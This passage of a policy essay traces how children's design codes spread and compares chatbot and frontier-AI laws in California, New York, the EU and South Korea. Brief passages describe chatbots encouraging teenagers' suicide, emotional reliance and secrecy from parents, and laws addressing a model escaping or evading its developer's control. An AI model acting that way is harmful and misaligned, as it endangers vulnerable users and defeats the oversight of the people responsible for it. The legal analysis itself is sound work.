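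In the EU, the GDPR also already required impact assessments. The Irish and Dutch texts explain when that requirement applies to services for children, so a company that objected to writing an assessment would have to challenge the GDPR.

European courts also judge restrictions on speech differently from US courts. The EU's Charter protects personal data and children's interests as well as freedom of expression, and judges ask whether a restriction is proportionate. A rule does not face anything like strict scrutiny just because it touches on content. Amazon, for example, challenged its classification under the Digital Services Act, arguing that the extra duties for very large platforms interfered with its rights, including its freedom of expression. In November 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the risks such platforms pose justified any interference.

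Australia's constitution has no bill of rights, only an implied freedom of political communication, which rules about location settings hardly affect. Canada's Charter protects expression more broadly but allows reasonable limits, and the commissioner's code is only guidance for now.

France's Constitutional Council blocked the country's age limit for social media, so foreign courts are not simply more willing to defer to governments. But recommendations from the CNIL, France's data protection authority, have been in place since 2021, and they let children stay on a service with better protection.

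Of the design codes outside the United States, Australia's may be the most likely to face a serious lawsuit. It will be binding and carry penalties from the start, and its central condition is undefined. A company could ask a court to decide whether the OAIC went further than the 2024 Act allows. Rountree and colleagues have already raised a similar objection about the privacy principles.

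## What companies changed beyond the borders of the law

A design code binds a company only where a government has adopted it. A 14-year-old in an American state without a privacy law can still get some of the British protections if the company behind her app runs the same version everywhere, which is known as the de facto Brussels effect. The summer of 2021 is the best period in which to look for this effect, because Britain then had the only design code with legal force and companies had until 2 September to conform to it.

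### The changes of summer 2021

| Company | Change | Announced | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Accounts private by default for ages 13 to 15 | Before August 2021 | At least the UK and the US |
| TikTok | Direct messages off by default for new users aged 16 and 17 | August 2021 | Worldwide |
| TikTok | No push notifications after 9pm for ages 13 to 15, or after 10pm for ages 16 and 17 | August 2021 | Worldwide |
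| Instagram | New accounts private by default for under-16s | July 2021 | Worldwide, with an age limit of 18 in certain countries |
| Instagram, Facebook, Messenger | Advertisers can target under-18s only by age, gender and location | 2021 | Worldwide, with a higher age limit in certain countries |
| Google Search | SafeSearch, a filter for explicit results, on for under-18s | August 2021 | Probably worldwide |
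| YouTube | Teenagers' uploads private, autoplay off, and break and bedtime reminders on by default | August 2021 | Probably worldwide |

The evidence is firmest for TikTok. TikTok (2021) announced on 12 August that its new settings for 13- to 17-year-olds would reach users globally over the following months, and published the news in Malaysia a day later. Shoosmiths' *Child's play*, a law firm note, reports that Instagram made its changes globally. The evidence for Google is more general. In an IAPP article, two former regulators who oversaw the code list YouTube's changes among the code's results and write that many American companies apply its standards worldwide. The regulator's own review, ICO's *Children's code evaluation* (2023), reports that some large platforms do the same.

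None of the best-known changes seems to have been limited to Britain, but the worldwide versions were often weaker than the British code. The code covers everyone under 18, while TikTok made accounts private by default only for users under 16, as did Instagram in most countries. Instagram used a different age limit elsewhere, which shows that a social media company can run different defaults in different places without much trouble.

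### Counting the changes

*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024), written for the Digital Futures for Children centre at the London School of Economics, has the fullest count of the changes companies made. Wood wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed since 2017 and why. Only eight replied, with limited information, so he searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for announcements and logged each change by date and type. He found 128 changes up to early 2024, of which Meta made 61, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11. The most changes in a single year were the 42 in 2021.

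Wood classed 63 of the 128 changes as "by default", meaning that the protection works without a child or parent doing anything. The four companies made only 12 of these before 2021, then 25 in that year, 21 of them in the summer and early autumn. This is the best evidence in the study that the code had an effect, because the code asked for safe defaults and the companies introduced many of them just before the deadline. Until then, they had mostly offered tools that users had to find and switch on.

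The total of 128 changes is less informative because Wood counted announcements, which gives a reminder to take a break the same weight as making millions of accounts private. He also missed changes that companies never announced, and was told that some of these were major. Companies often didn't state which countries a change covered, so the total can't be divided into British and worldwide changes. Wood also has an interest in the result, because he oversaw the code as a deputy commissioner at the ICO, and 5Rights, the charity that campaigned for it, funds the centre. He lists every change, so others can check the count, but his explanation of it calls for more caution.

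Mootz and Blocker (2024), in *UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment*, counted 91 changes on six platforms between May 2018 and September 2023, and described all of them as "catalyzed by the Code". Their method could not have shown that a change had another cause, because researchers read companies' press releases and kept any change that affected British users and brought a platform closer to the code, whatever the reason for it. The period starts almost a year before the ICO published a draft of the code. One of their examples is a YouTube system that asks some viewers for a credit card to prove their age, which Wood connects with an EU directive on video services.

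### Which law caused them

Companies seldom explain why they changed something. Wood found only five cases that referred to a specific law, four to the EU's Digital Services Act and one to the video directive. No company mentioned the British code. He suggests that companies see little to gain from praising a law, since praise might encourage more laws.

The companies were more open with legislators. In September 2020 a TikTok executive told a committee of the British Parliament that the code was "already changing our business operations", a year before the deadline. Google wrote to Parliament in September 2021 that it had added protections for children and teenagers to comply. The next month another TikTok executive told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had "voluntarily implemented much of" the code in the United States, and Snap's representative said it was looking at how to apply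 the code in other markets. These statements are the best direct evidence that the code itself spread through products. But a company appearing before the Senate had a reason to suggest that American children were already protected without a new law.

Companies faced other pressures besides the code at the time. When TikTok, Google and Facebook tightened their settings, Bloomberg Government's *Social Platforms Feel Policy Pressure on Teen Privacy Controls* (2021) attributed the changes to policy pressure in general, while SiliconANGLE's *TikTok becomes next social media company to introduce new child safety features* (2021) mentioned both the British deadline and complaints from American politicians.

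Dates help to separate some of these causes. Frances Haugen's leak of Facebook documents became public in autumn 2021, after the companies had announced the changes in the table, so it can't explain them, though it could explain some later ones. The former regulators writing for the IAPP credit the code with Instagram's parental supervision tools, but Wood dates the app's family centre to 2022, and the code does not require parental controls.

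Advertising seems to have changed in two steps. Meta limited the targeting of teenagers in 2021, when the British code was about to apply. By 2023, when the Digital Services Act was about to ban showing children adverts based on profiling, all four companies in Wood's study had stopped doing so. Wood attributes the first step to Britain and the second to the EU, which is plausible because each step resembles what the approaching law required.

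An American case shows how easily a company's changes can be credited to the wrong law. In December 2022 Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, agreed to pay $520 million to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC had objected, among other things, to voice and text chat being on by default for children. Epic then set chat to "Nobody" and hid profile details for players under 18. Wood attributes high-privacy defaults in gaming to the British code in one chapter, and Epic's changes to the FTC's action in another. Epic announced the settings in a post about the settlement, so the FTC's action is the more likely cause.

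The de facto route is hard to measure because the evidence of cause is weakest for the changes that spread furthest. When a company changes its product only in Britain, British law is almost certainly the reason, but a worldwide change could also be a response to American senators, EU law or bad publicity.

### Whether the settings protect anyone

According to 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), Wood's second study, which covers 2024 to 2026, recorded 108 changes across 70 platforms, and only five companies answered his questions. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had moved from safe defaults towards tools for users. Posos Devrani's *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* (2026) explains that this matters because a default requires no action from a family, while a parent has to find a tool, understand it and turn it on. Few parents do this.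 Snap told the Senate in 2024 that about 400,000 of its 60 million users under 18 had parental controls, which is less than 1%.

Part of the shift may have an innocent explanation, because companies that changed their main defaults in 2021 had fewer left to change. Posos Devrani accepts this possibility but also thinks tools are easier to announce and harder to verify than changes to defaults.

Neither of Wood's studies tested whether a setting works. The ICO came closer when it reviewed social media and video platforms for its children's code strategy. The ICO's *Children's code strategy* (2025) explains that the review looked at the settings and privacy information that platforms show to child users, but involved no contact with other users. Such a check can show that a profile starts out private, but not whether a stranger can still reach the child. The ICO also invited two platforms to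 undergo voluntary audits of their recommendation systems, and both declined.

In December 2025 the ICO reported that improvements since April 2024 had affected more than three million child users. That figure counts the children on each platform that made changes, including a child twice if they use two of them, and does not measure how many children are safer.

Other evidence suggests that many children never get the settings meant for them. Posos Devrani cites a 2026 survey by the non-profit Internet Matters in which almost half of British children thought age checks were easy to bypass and about a third had done it. 5Rights Foundation's *UK's Protection of Children Code* reports that around a third of 9- to 12-year-olds use TikTok, whose minimum age is 13, and that 52% of children reported at least one of the harms covered by the Online Safety Act in the past year. These surveys don't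 measure what would have happened without the new defaults, but they make it hard to argue that changing the defaults was enough.

### When a change goes worldwide

After the ICO contacted Dailymotion, a French video-sharing platform, the company wrote a plain-language summary of its terms and privacy policy and added a notice that reminds children, before they upload a video, not to reveal personal information. It introduced both changes in the UK first and then worldwide, and told the ICO about its costs and reasons.

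The work took Dailymotion a few hours. After that, a British-only version would have saved almost no work, and staff would have had to track which users saw which text. Neither change removed a feature or reduced advertising income. The summary also helped the company comply with EU and US laws, which gave it some legal reason to extend the summary beyond Britain. Dailymotion said that without the ICO it would have acted later and made different changes. The ICO therefore affected users in other countries, but only through two improvements that cost the company very little.

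By contrast, Poki, a free gaming site with more than 60 million users, changed its practices only in the UK, though for adults as well as children. 5Rights Foundation's *Poki* (2024) describes how the site tracked children by default and passed their data, including precise location, to about 360 other companies. 5Rights sent a legal letter in March 2023. Over the next eight months Poki restricted cookies, stopped tracking precise location and replaced adverts based on profiles with adverts based on the page a user was viewing.

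The incentives explain both halves of that decision:

1. Poki earned money from the data, and adverts based on profiles usually sell for more. Extending the change would have put that income at risk in every other country, where most of its users probably live.
2. The legal threat came from Britain. A complaint to the ICO could have led to an order or a fine there, but it could not have reached Poki's treatment of, say, American players.
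3. A website can estimate a visitor's country from the internet connection, so limiting the change to Britain was easy. Finding out which British visitors were children would have been harder and would have meant collecting more data. Poki avoided the problem by protecting everyone.

5Rights presents Poki as proof that companies can follow the code without damaging their business. Poki kept operating in Britain, which supports that claim, but the company would have had little reason to limit the redesign to Britain if the changes had cost nothing.

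Advertising rules seem to stay local more often than privacy defaults. Pinterest ended targeted paid adverts for 13- to 17-year-olds in the UK and the EU, and Roblox stopped letting advertisers select teenagers by gender in Europe. Wood cites an estimate of the money involved, nearly $11 billion earned by six large platforms from American users under 18 in 2022.

Lost revenue does not always determine whether companies extend a change beyond the law's borders. Meta limited how advertisers could target teenagers in many countries, but it could still sell adverts aimed at them by age, gender and location. X told the ICO that it would have stopped advertising to under-18s anyway, to fit its global policy.

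If the photo-sharing app's owner reasons in the same way, the girl in the American state without a privacy law will probably get a private profile and have location sharing off, because those settings cost the company little and other governments may soon require them. The owner is less likely to stop profiling her, because profiling helps to sell adverts and keep her looking at pictures. There may not even be a British change to copy, since by May 2025 the ICO had discussed recommendation systems with seven platforms and none had altered its system as a result.

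This fits only part of Bradford's theory. Companies did extend cheap protections worldwide before other governments required them, but they could have limited them to Britain, so they acted for convenience and reputation more than because of technical difficulty. Most of them did not lobby for the same rules elsewhere. TikTok's executive told the Senate that the company would "strongly and enthusiastically support that kind of child safety law". Yet TikTok, Meta, Google and Snap all belonged to NetChoice, which sued 14 months later to stop California's version. Companies can weaken voluntary defaults when they like, but California's act would have exposed them to penalties.

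## Rules for companion chatbots

In 2023 the ICO had to work out what its code requires of a chatbot. On 27 February, Snap launched My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT models, for paying Snapchat subscribers. Snap opened it to every British user on 19 April, the day before the company was due to discuss it with the ICO. Between those two releases, more than a third of My AI's daily users were aged 13 to 17, according to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024).

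The inquiry centred on Snap's impact assessment. Snap finished the first version three days before launch and had revised it three times by the end of May. In all four versions, Snap rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it "accepted" without giving reasons. The first two versions listed no safeguards specific to children. Snap did not consult the ICO before launch, despite the "high" rating.

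In October 2023 the regulator announced a provisional finding that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of My AI, "particularly to children" (ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023). A final notice would have stopped Snap from using British users' data for My AI until it produced an adequate assessment. Snap sent a fifth version of its assessment in November. This one explained its ratings, listed safeguards that Snap had considered and rejected, and went through each of the design code's 15 standards for teenage users. One risk it named was that teenagers might rely on My AI for emotional support and become isolated or lonely.

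On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that the fifth version met the legal requirements, so it had no grounds for an enforcement notice. It also accepted a signed statement that Snap had judged the risk to be medium and recorded it as "high" by mistake, though it remarked that nobody had noticed the mistake in four versions. The ICO did not endorse Snap's conclusions, such as its view that people would be "more tentative" with a chatbot than with a search engine.

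The code's method worked on a new technology without any change to the law, but only after the chatbot had launched. Snap kept the chatbot running throughout, and the ICO mostly obtained a better risk assessment, along with some changes to Snap's privacy notices and parental tools. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told the industry to assess such risks before bringing products to market.

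### A code for AI without a law behind it

The 5Rights Foundation tried to repeat its earlier success by publishing the *Children & AI Design Code* (2025), which covers any AI system that affects children. The code's contributors include Steve Wood, who counted companies' product changes. 5Rights Foundation (2025) told the British Parliament that the code sets nine criteria for developers to consider throughout a product's life. A checklist lists actions for applying them at each stage.

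When 5Rights launched the code in March 2025, it asked businesses to adopt it and regulators to build it into enforceable standards (5Rights Foundation, *Reclaiming AI for the next generation*, 2025). No company or regulator appears to have publicly adopted it since, and unlike the 2020 code, it has no statute behind it. 5Rights has also argued that Britain should enforce the 2020 code more strongly against AI products (5Rights Foundation, *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms*). The Snap case partly supports this, although a rule about data gives regulators limited control over what a chatbot tells a teenager.

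### California's two chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, regulates companion chatbots. It defines them as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its maker calls it. Legislative staff think it can cover general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The law exempts customer service bots, simple voice-controlled speakers and some video game characters.

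SB 243 takes little from the design codes. Its extra duties towards minors apply only if the company knows that the user is a minor, which is closer to COPPA than to the codes' "likely to be accessed by children" test. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is much closer to the codes. The table compares the two acts, using the text of SB 1119 in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Element | SB 243 | SB 1119 | In the design codes? |
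|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out age | Depends on what the company knows | Age signal from the operating system, or protect everyone | Yes |
| Risk assessment | None | Before launch and before major changes | Yes |
| Default settings | Break reminder every three hours for minors | No memory of past chats, no push notifications, one hour per session and two per day | Yes, but the time limits are new |
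| Data and advertising | None | No selling children's data, no adverts based on profiles | Yes |
| Parental controls | None | Parents can change every default and block under-16s | In some, such as Nebraska's |
| Independent audit | None | By 2029, then every two years | In South Carolina's |
| Disclosure that it is AI | Required if users could be misled, and always for known minors | Repeated notices to children | No |
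| Crisis protocol | Refer users to crisis services | Also alert a linked parent or offer a direct helpline connection if the danger is imminent | No |
| Limits on conversation | Measures against sexual images and prompting | Measures against 14 kinds of output | No |
| Private lawsuits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages for a child who suffers harm | Not in California's |

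Nine of the UK's 15 standards have a recognisable counterpart in SB 1119: impact assessments, age, transparency, default settings, data sharing, parental monitoring, profiling, nudging and online tools. In SB 243, only the transparency standard has a near counterpart. Neither law includes the best-interests standard, and nor does California's new design code.

Suppose the photo-sharing app adds a chatbot "friend", and the 14-year-old lives in California. Once SB 1119 fully applies, the company must do the following:

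1. Before launch, it assesses the risk of four kinds of harm to children, says how it tested for them, and takes reasonable steps to reduce any risk it finds.
2. It gets her age bracket from her phone, or gives all users the children's protections.
3. It switches off memory and notifications, and ends her sessions after an hour. Only a parent with a linked account can change this. If no parent has linked one, the settings stay as they are.
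4. It takes reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from, among other things, claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest, encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support, or telling her to hide her use of it.
5. If it decides that she is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it tells a linked parent, unless that would put her at serious risk, or gives her a quick way to reach a crisis line. It must have told her beforehand that a parent might hear of it.

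The warning that a parent might be told follows the British standard on parental monitoring. The locked settings differ from British practice, which lets teenagers change their own settings.

Large operators must have their first audit by 1 January 2029. Companies with under $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor signs the report under penalty of perjury, the Attorney General receives a summary, and the company publishes a shorter one. The Attorney General can demand the full report only for cause. The industry won concessions on audits, since the version before the Assembly in July had required them every year and given researchers access to the audit data.

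Children and parents can sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings and the conversation rules, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. A claim for emotional harm must involve serious distress. Prosecutors can seek the same penalties per affected child as under the new design code.

A company can avoid most of these duties by banning minors, but it must then check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, had already announced a ban on under-18s in October 2025 after several lawsuits. Two platforms also became adults-only after the ICO questioned them.

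SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's rules for known minors that day, but most of the duties above don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California will have no rule requiring break reminders for teenagers and none specifically against sexual images in their chats, though the general suicide protocol stays in force. The gap looks like an oversight. The same legislative session also left a drafting error in the design code's ban on dark patterns.

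The rule for toys is stricter. According to Orrick, SB 867 bans until 2031 the sale of toys for under-16s that contain a companion chatbot. In the ICO's example of a talking teddy bear, the toy needed only a light to show when it was recording.

### Who wrote the rules

Buffy Wicks, who wrote both of California's design codes, was one of three legislators behind the chatbot bill SB 1119, according to *A Victory for Children* from Senator Steve Padilla's office. SB 1119 lists the same four harms as the new design code's duty of care, and both use the phrase "a reasonable child". The list was in SB 1119 by 25 June 2026, eight weeks before legislators added it to the design code. The wording probably originated in Maryland's code, but it may have reached California's design code through SB 1119, a law about AI.

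Newsom also signed the two acts on the same day, but only SB 1119, the chatbot act, requires a risk assessment. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) explains that the design code lost its assessment because of the Ninth Circuit's ruling. The legislators must have thought that the ruling applies to a company's opinions about its users' posts but not to its tests of its own product.

The industry played a larger role in these rules than in the design codes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) traces the history. In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill sponsored by Common Sense Media, because it might have effectively banned chatbots for minors. He promised a new bill that would serve the "best interests of children". Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026),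 which would have rewritten SB 243's chapter to require parental alerts, published safety policies and independent audits. Child safety groups objected to OpenAI writing its own regulations, and the sponsors put the measure on hold. SB 1119 was intended to build on the measure's framework.

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, and a group representing start-ups complained about the cost. But OpenAI already had much of what the act requires. After the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued over his conversations with ChatGPT, the company announced linked parent accounts, a way for parents to disable memory, and alerts when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. The act, known as Adam's Law, requires features much like all three. Companies changed their products to comply with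 the British code, whereas OpenAI's features came before the California rule that resembles them. Bradford would expect this when a firm has something to gain by holding rivals to its own standard.

### The other states

New York passed the first of these laws a few months before SB 243, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). Nine more states had followed by the summer of 2026: Washington, Oregon, Idaho, Nebraska, Iowa, Georgia, Connecticut, Colorado and Hawaii (Inside Privacy, 2026). Most of them require a clear notice to minors that the service is artificial, and many require steps against sexual content. Many also prohibit "manipulative engagement techniques", such as prompting a child to return for companionship.

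Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa require parental tools for children under 13, and for older children where the risks make the tools appropriate. Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado require them for everyone under 18. At least the first three states probably drew on a shared model text, since they are unlikely to have chosen the same split at 13 independently.

The newer laws do not seem to be based on California's. SB 243 has no provision for parental tools, and the phrase "manipulative engagement techniques" appears in neither of California's acts. SB 243 and many of the newer laws do share the phrase "clear and conspicuous", but it is so common in American consumer law that it is weak evidence of copying. The split at age 13 resembles COPPA more than any design code. These states mainly share with the codes the idea that companies should build in protection for children, but they attach that idea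 to different rules.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Much of this legislation would be hard to defend if courts gave a chatbot's words the same protection as a newspaper's. SB 1119's limits on flattery, romance and claims of consciousness are, by any ordinary reading, restrictions on content.

The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after developing a romantic relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge rejected that defence and let the case continue on a product liability theory. The judge was not prepared to call the output speech at that early stage, but did not rule that it never could be. The case then settled, so no appeals court reviewed the point.

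The Assembly committee's staff defended SB 1119 by citing Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in *Moody* that constitutional protection may weaken when an AI system, rather than a person, makes the choices. They also relied on the law professor Cass Sunstein, who argues that AI has no speech rights of its own, although restricting it may violate people's rights.

That exception could be large. The staff quote Eugene Volokh and other scholars, who point out that when people carefully craft a model's output, it may carry their ideas. Snap wrote guidelines for how My AI should respond, and SB 1119 depends on companies being able to steer their chatbots away from flattery. The more control a company has, the better its claim that the words are partly its own, so the state's argument for regulating the output is in tension with its argument that the output is nobody's speech. Users may also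 have a right to receive the output, whoever the speaker is.

No trade association appears to have sued over a chatbot law by early December 2026. NetChoice's November lawsuits concerned other rules for children online, in New York and Vermont (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). It may only be waiting until the laws are about to take effect, as it did in Vermont. Congress could also displace all these laws. Meanwhile, cases about social media give some idea of which provisions are most exposed:

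- **Time limits.** Virginia's blocked one-hour default is the nearest precedent. The state had defended it as a reasonable limit on the time and manner of speech, aimed at "addictive features", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia (2026). California's two-hour limit is longer, but it covers 16- and 17-year-olds as well, and nobody can lift it for a teenager whose parent has no linked account.
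- **Warnings.** In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that made social media companies tell minors about health effects (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). NetChoice is now challenging New York's warning labels as words the state forces websites to speak (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). A notice that a chatbot is not human is a plain fact and should be easier to defend. SB 243's other notice, that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, is closer to an opinion.
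- **Risk assessments.** SB 1119 does not refer to "harmful content", and the company need not send its assessment to the Attorney General. It must still publish how it prevents severe emotional harm, and it can hardly test for that without judging what its chatbot tells children.

On present evidence, the AI notices and the limits on data look most likely to survive a court challenge, and the time limits least likely. A ruling that chatbot output is not speech would allow nearly all of the rules to stand.

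### Why chatbot laws spread faster

Eleven states had chatbot laws by the summer of 2026, about a year after the first. Design codes took four years to reach seven states, or ten counting those that put the rules in privacy laws. The difference was largest in the early months. No other state passed a standalone design code in the year after Newsom signed California's in 2022, while nine states passed chatbot laws within about nine months of SB 243.

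The counts are not quite comparable, because a law that requires a notice and some parental tools is easier to pass than a code for most of the internet. Support among California legislators does not explain the gap. SB 243 passed the Senate 33 to 3 and the Assembly 59 to 1 (LegiScan's *CA SB243*, 2025), but the 2022 code had passed the full Senate unanimously.

The gap opened before any court had ruled, so the absence of an injunction does not explain how it began. Judge Freeman's order gave doubters in other states a reason to wait, but it came only at the end of the first year. NetChoice had already sued by then, which may have worried some legislators.

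The teenagers' deaths are a better explanation. Supporters of the design codes relied on leaked research and surveys, which pointed to small harms to millions of children. Supporters of chatbot bills could cite named teenagers who had died and transcripts of their last conversations. In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states wrote to the leading AI companies about chatbots that encouraged suicide, sexual contact and secrecy from parents. Lawsuits keep adding to this evidence. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects Florida's case against OpenAI to become a model for other plaintiffs and show lawmakers which problems to address.

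Narrow scope probably also helped. The 2022 design code could apply to newspapers, ticket sellers and shops, so they all had reason to worry about it. Few of them run AI companions, so a chatbot bill faces less opposition at first. One of the largest companies it covers had also already offered to write the rules.

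## Rules for frontier AI developers and what the record predicts

California's chatbot laws share a subject with the design codes, since both protect children. Laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have little to do with children. They are therefore a harder test of whether the codes' history is any guide to AI rules in general. That history supports five predictions:

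1. Guidance hardens into statute when it moves to a legal system without a specialist regulator. Nobody there can interpret a phrase like "compelling reason" case by case, so legislators have to write out the duties and penalties themselves.
2. In the United States, duties to write opinions about harm fall first, because judges treat them as compelled speech. Factual disclosures and default settings last longer.
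3. Later laws copy the latest court ruling. Sponsors delete what the judges blocked, because colleagues will ask whether the bill can survive a lawsuit.
4. Companies apply a rule worldwide only if it costs them little.
5. A blunter rival may overtake the original rule, as age limits overtook design codes, because voters understand it easily and companies can tell what it requires.

All five come from one family of laws, which overlapping groups of campaigners promoted, so we should expect some of them to fail elsewhere.

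### The laws as they stand

AI laws often identify the most capable models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Most American laws set the threshold at 10^26. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Covers | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Strictest duties above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
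| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year on fines | Safety duties above 10^26 | Assess and reduce risks, and report to the science ministry |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Above 10^26, with fuller duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | Publish a safety framework and register with the state |
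| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in 2027 | Frontier developers | Safety framework, with mandatory outside evaluation |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Repealed in May 2026, before it took effect | AI in decisions such as hiring and lending | Write impact assessments on discrimination |
| Colorado's replacement act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Automated decisions of the same kind | Notify people, let them correct data and offer human review |

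The EU's duties for general-purpose models started on time. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are running late because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to 16 months.

South Korea's act covers both subjects. Its "high-impact" category resembles the EU's high-risk one, and the science ministry fills in the details through a decree and guidelines. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer.

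Colorado's legislators first postponed their 2024 AI act from February to June 2026. They then repealed and replaced it on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

### One duty in two systems

The duty to publish a safety framework and assess severe risks has spread further than any other. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in 2023, as voluntary policies on when a model becomes too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Twenty companies made a similar promise in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. California's SB 1047 would have made such promises legally binding and required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September and commissioned a report from academics instead. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills then moved away from liability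 and towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto. Suppose a large developer is about to release a model that is unusually good at biology. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it must do the following:

1. Its framework, already on its website, explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.
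2. The developer tests the model against thresholds it has chosen itself and applies the safeguards its framework describes.
3. By the day of release, it publishes a summary of the assessment and its results, and says how far outside evaluators took part. It can put this in the "system card" that companies already publish with new models.
4. It may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must explain the cuts and keep the full text for five years.
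5. If something goes badly wrong later, it tells the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, it tells an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. But the state sets no standard for what developers should promise in their frameworks, so they can lower their legal risk by promising less. California Assembly staff described the bill as simply requiring developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

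In the EU, the same developer would have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The AI Act gives little detail on how to do this. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail, and companies that sign it can use it to show compliance. The developer would send its framework to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary where that helps to reduce risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, notes that the code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which no American state law does. The code also requires outside evaluation, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

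The EU's arrangement closely resembles the one behind the British design code, in which broad duties bind companies while a regulator applies detailed guidance. South Korea, which also has a ministry for this work, chose a similar arrangement. California had no AI regulator and wrote its duties into a statute, as it had with its own design code.

The prediction about hardening therefore holds for the legal form but not for the content, because California's statute demands less than the EU's voluntary code. California's legislators turned flexible British guidance into strict rules with large penalties in 2022, but in 2025 they let each company set its own standards.

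New York may yet create the missing regulator. Its new oversight office opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office is tiny, with its first full-time hire reported in September in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The same article reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was also raising the possibility of a mandatory "kill switch", an idea that had helped to defeat SB 1047.

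### Copying, or the same people in several rooms

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, tentatively concluded that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread through both companies' products and other governments' laws. It found spread through products especially likely for large American companies selling high-risk systems.

The EU's high-risk rules have so far had little influence on legislation in the United States. Colorado's 2024 act was the American law closest to them, and it never took effect. Several states have instead enacted laws that resemble the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's original 2021 proposal. South Korea's high-impact category supports the study better.

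CSIS also doubts that the rules for frontier AI developers came from Brussels. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the 10^26 threshold before EU negotiators had finished their own chapter on the subject. CSIS calls the process coevolution instead, because the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on most of the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped to lead another of the code's groups and co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025), which Newsom commissioned. Anderljung, a scholar of the Brussels effect, reviewed a draft of that report.

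I find CSIS's account more convincing than the explanation that one side of the Atlantic simply copied the other. It also resembles the history of the design codes, in which 5Rights worked on the British code, the UN committee's advice and California's act.

The copying between American states is plain. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with its own coverage test, based partly on whether a model had cost $100 million to train. Hochul signed it in December, three months after Newsom signed SB 53, and the final version uses California's thresholds. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes both laws as referring to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Newsom had offered his law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

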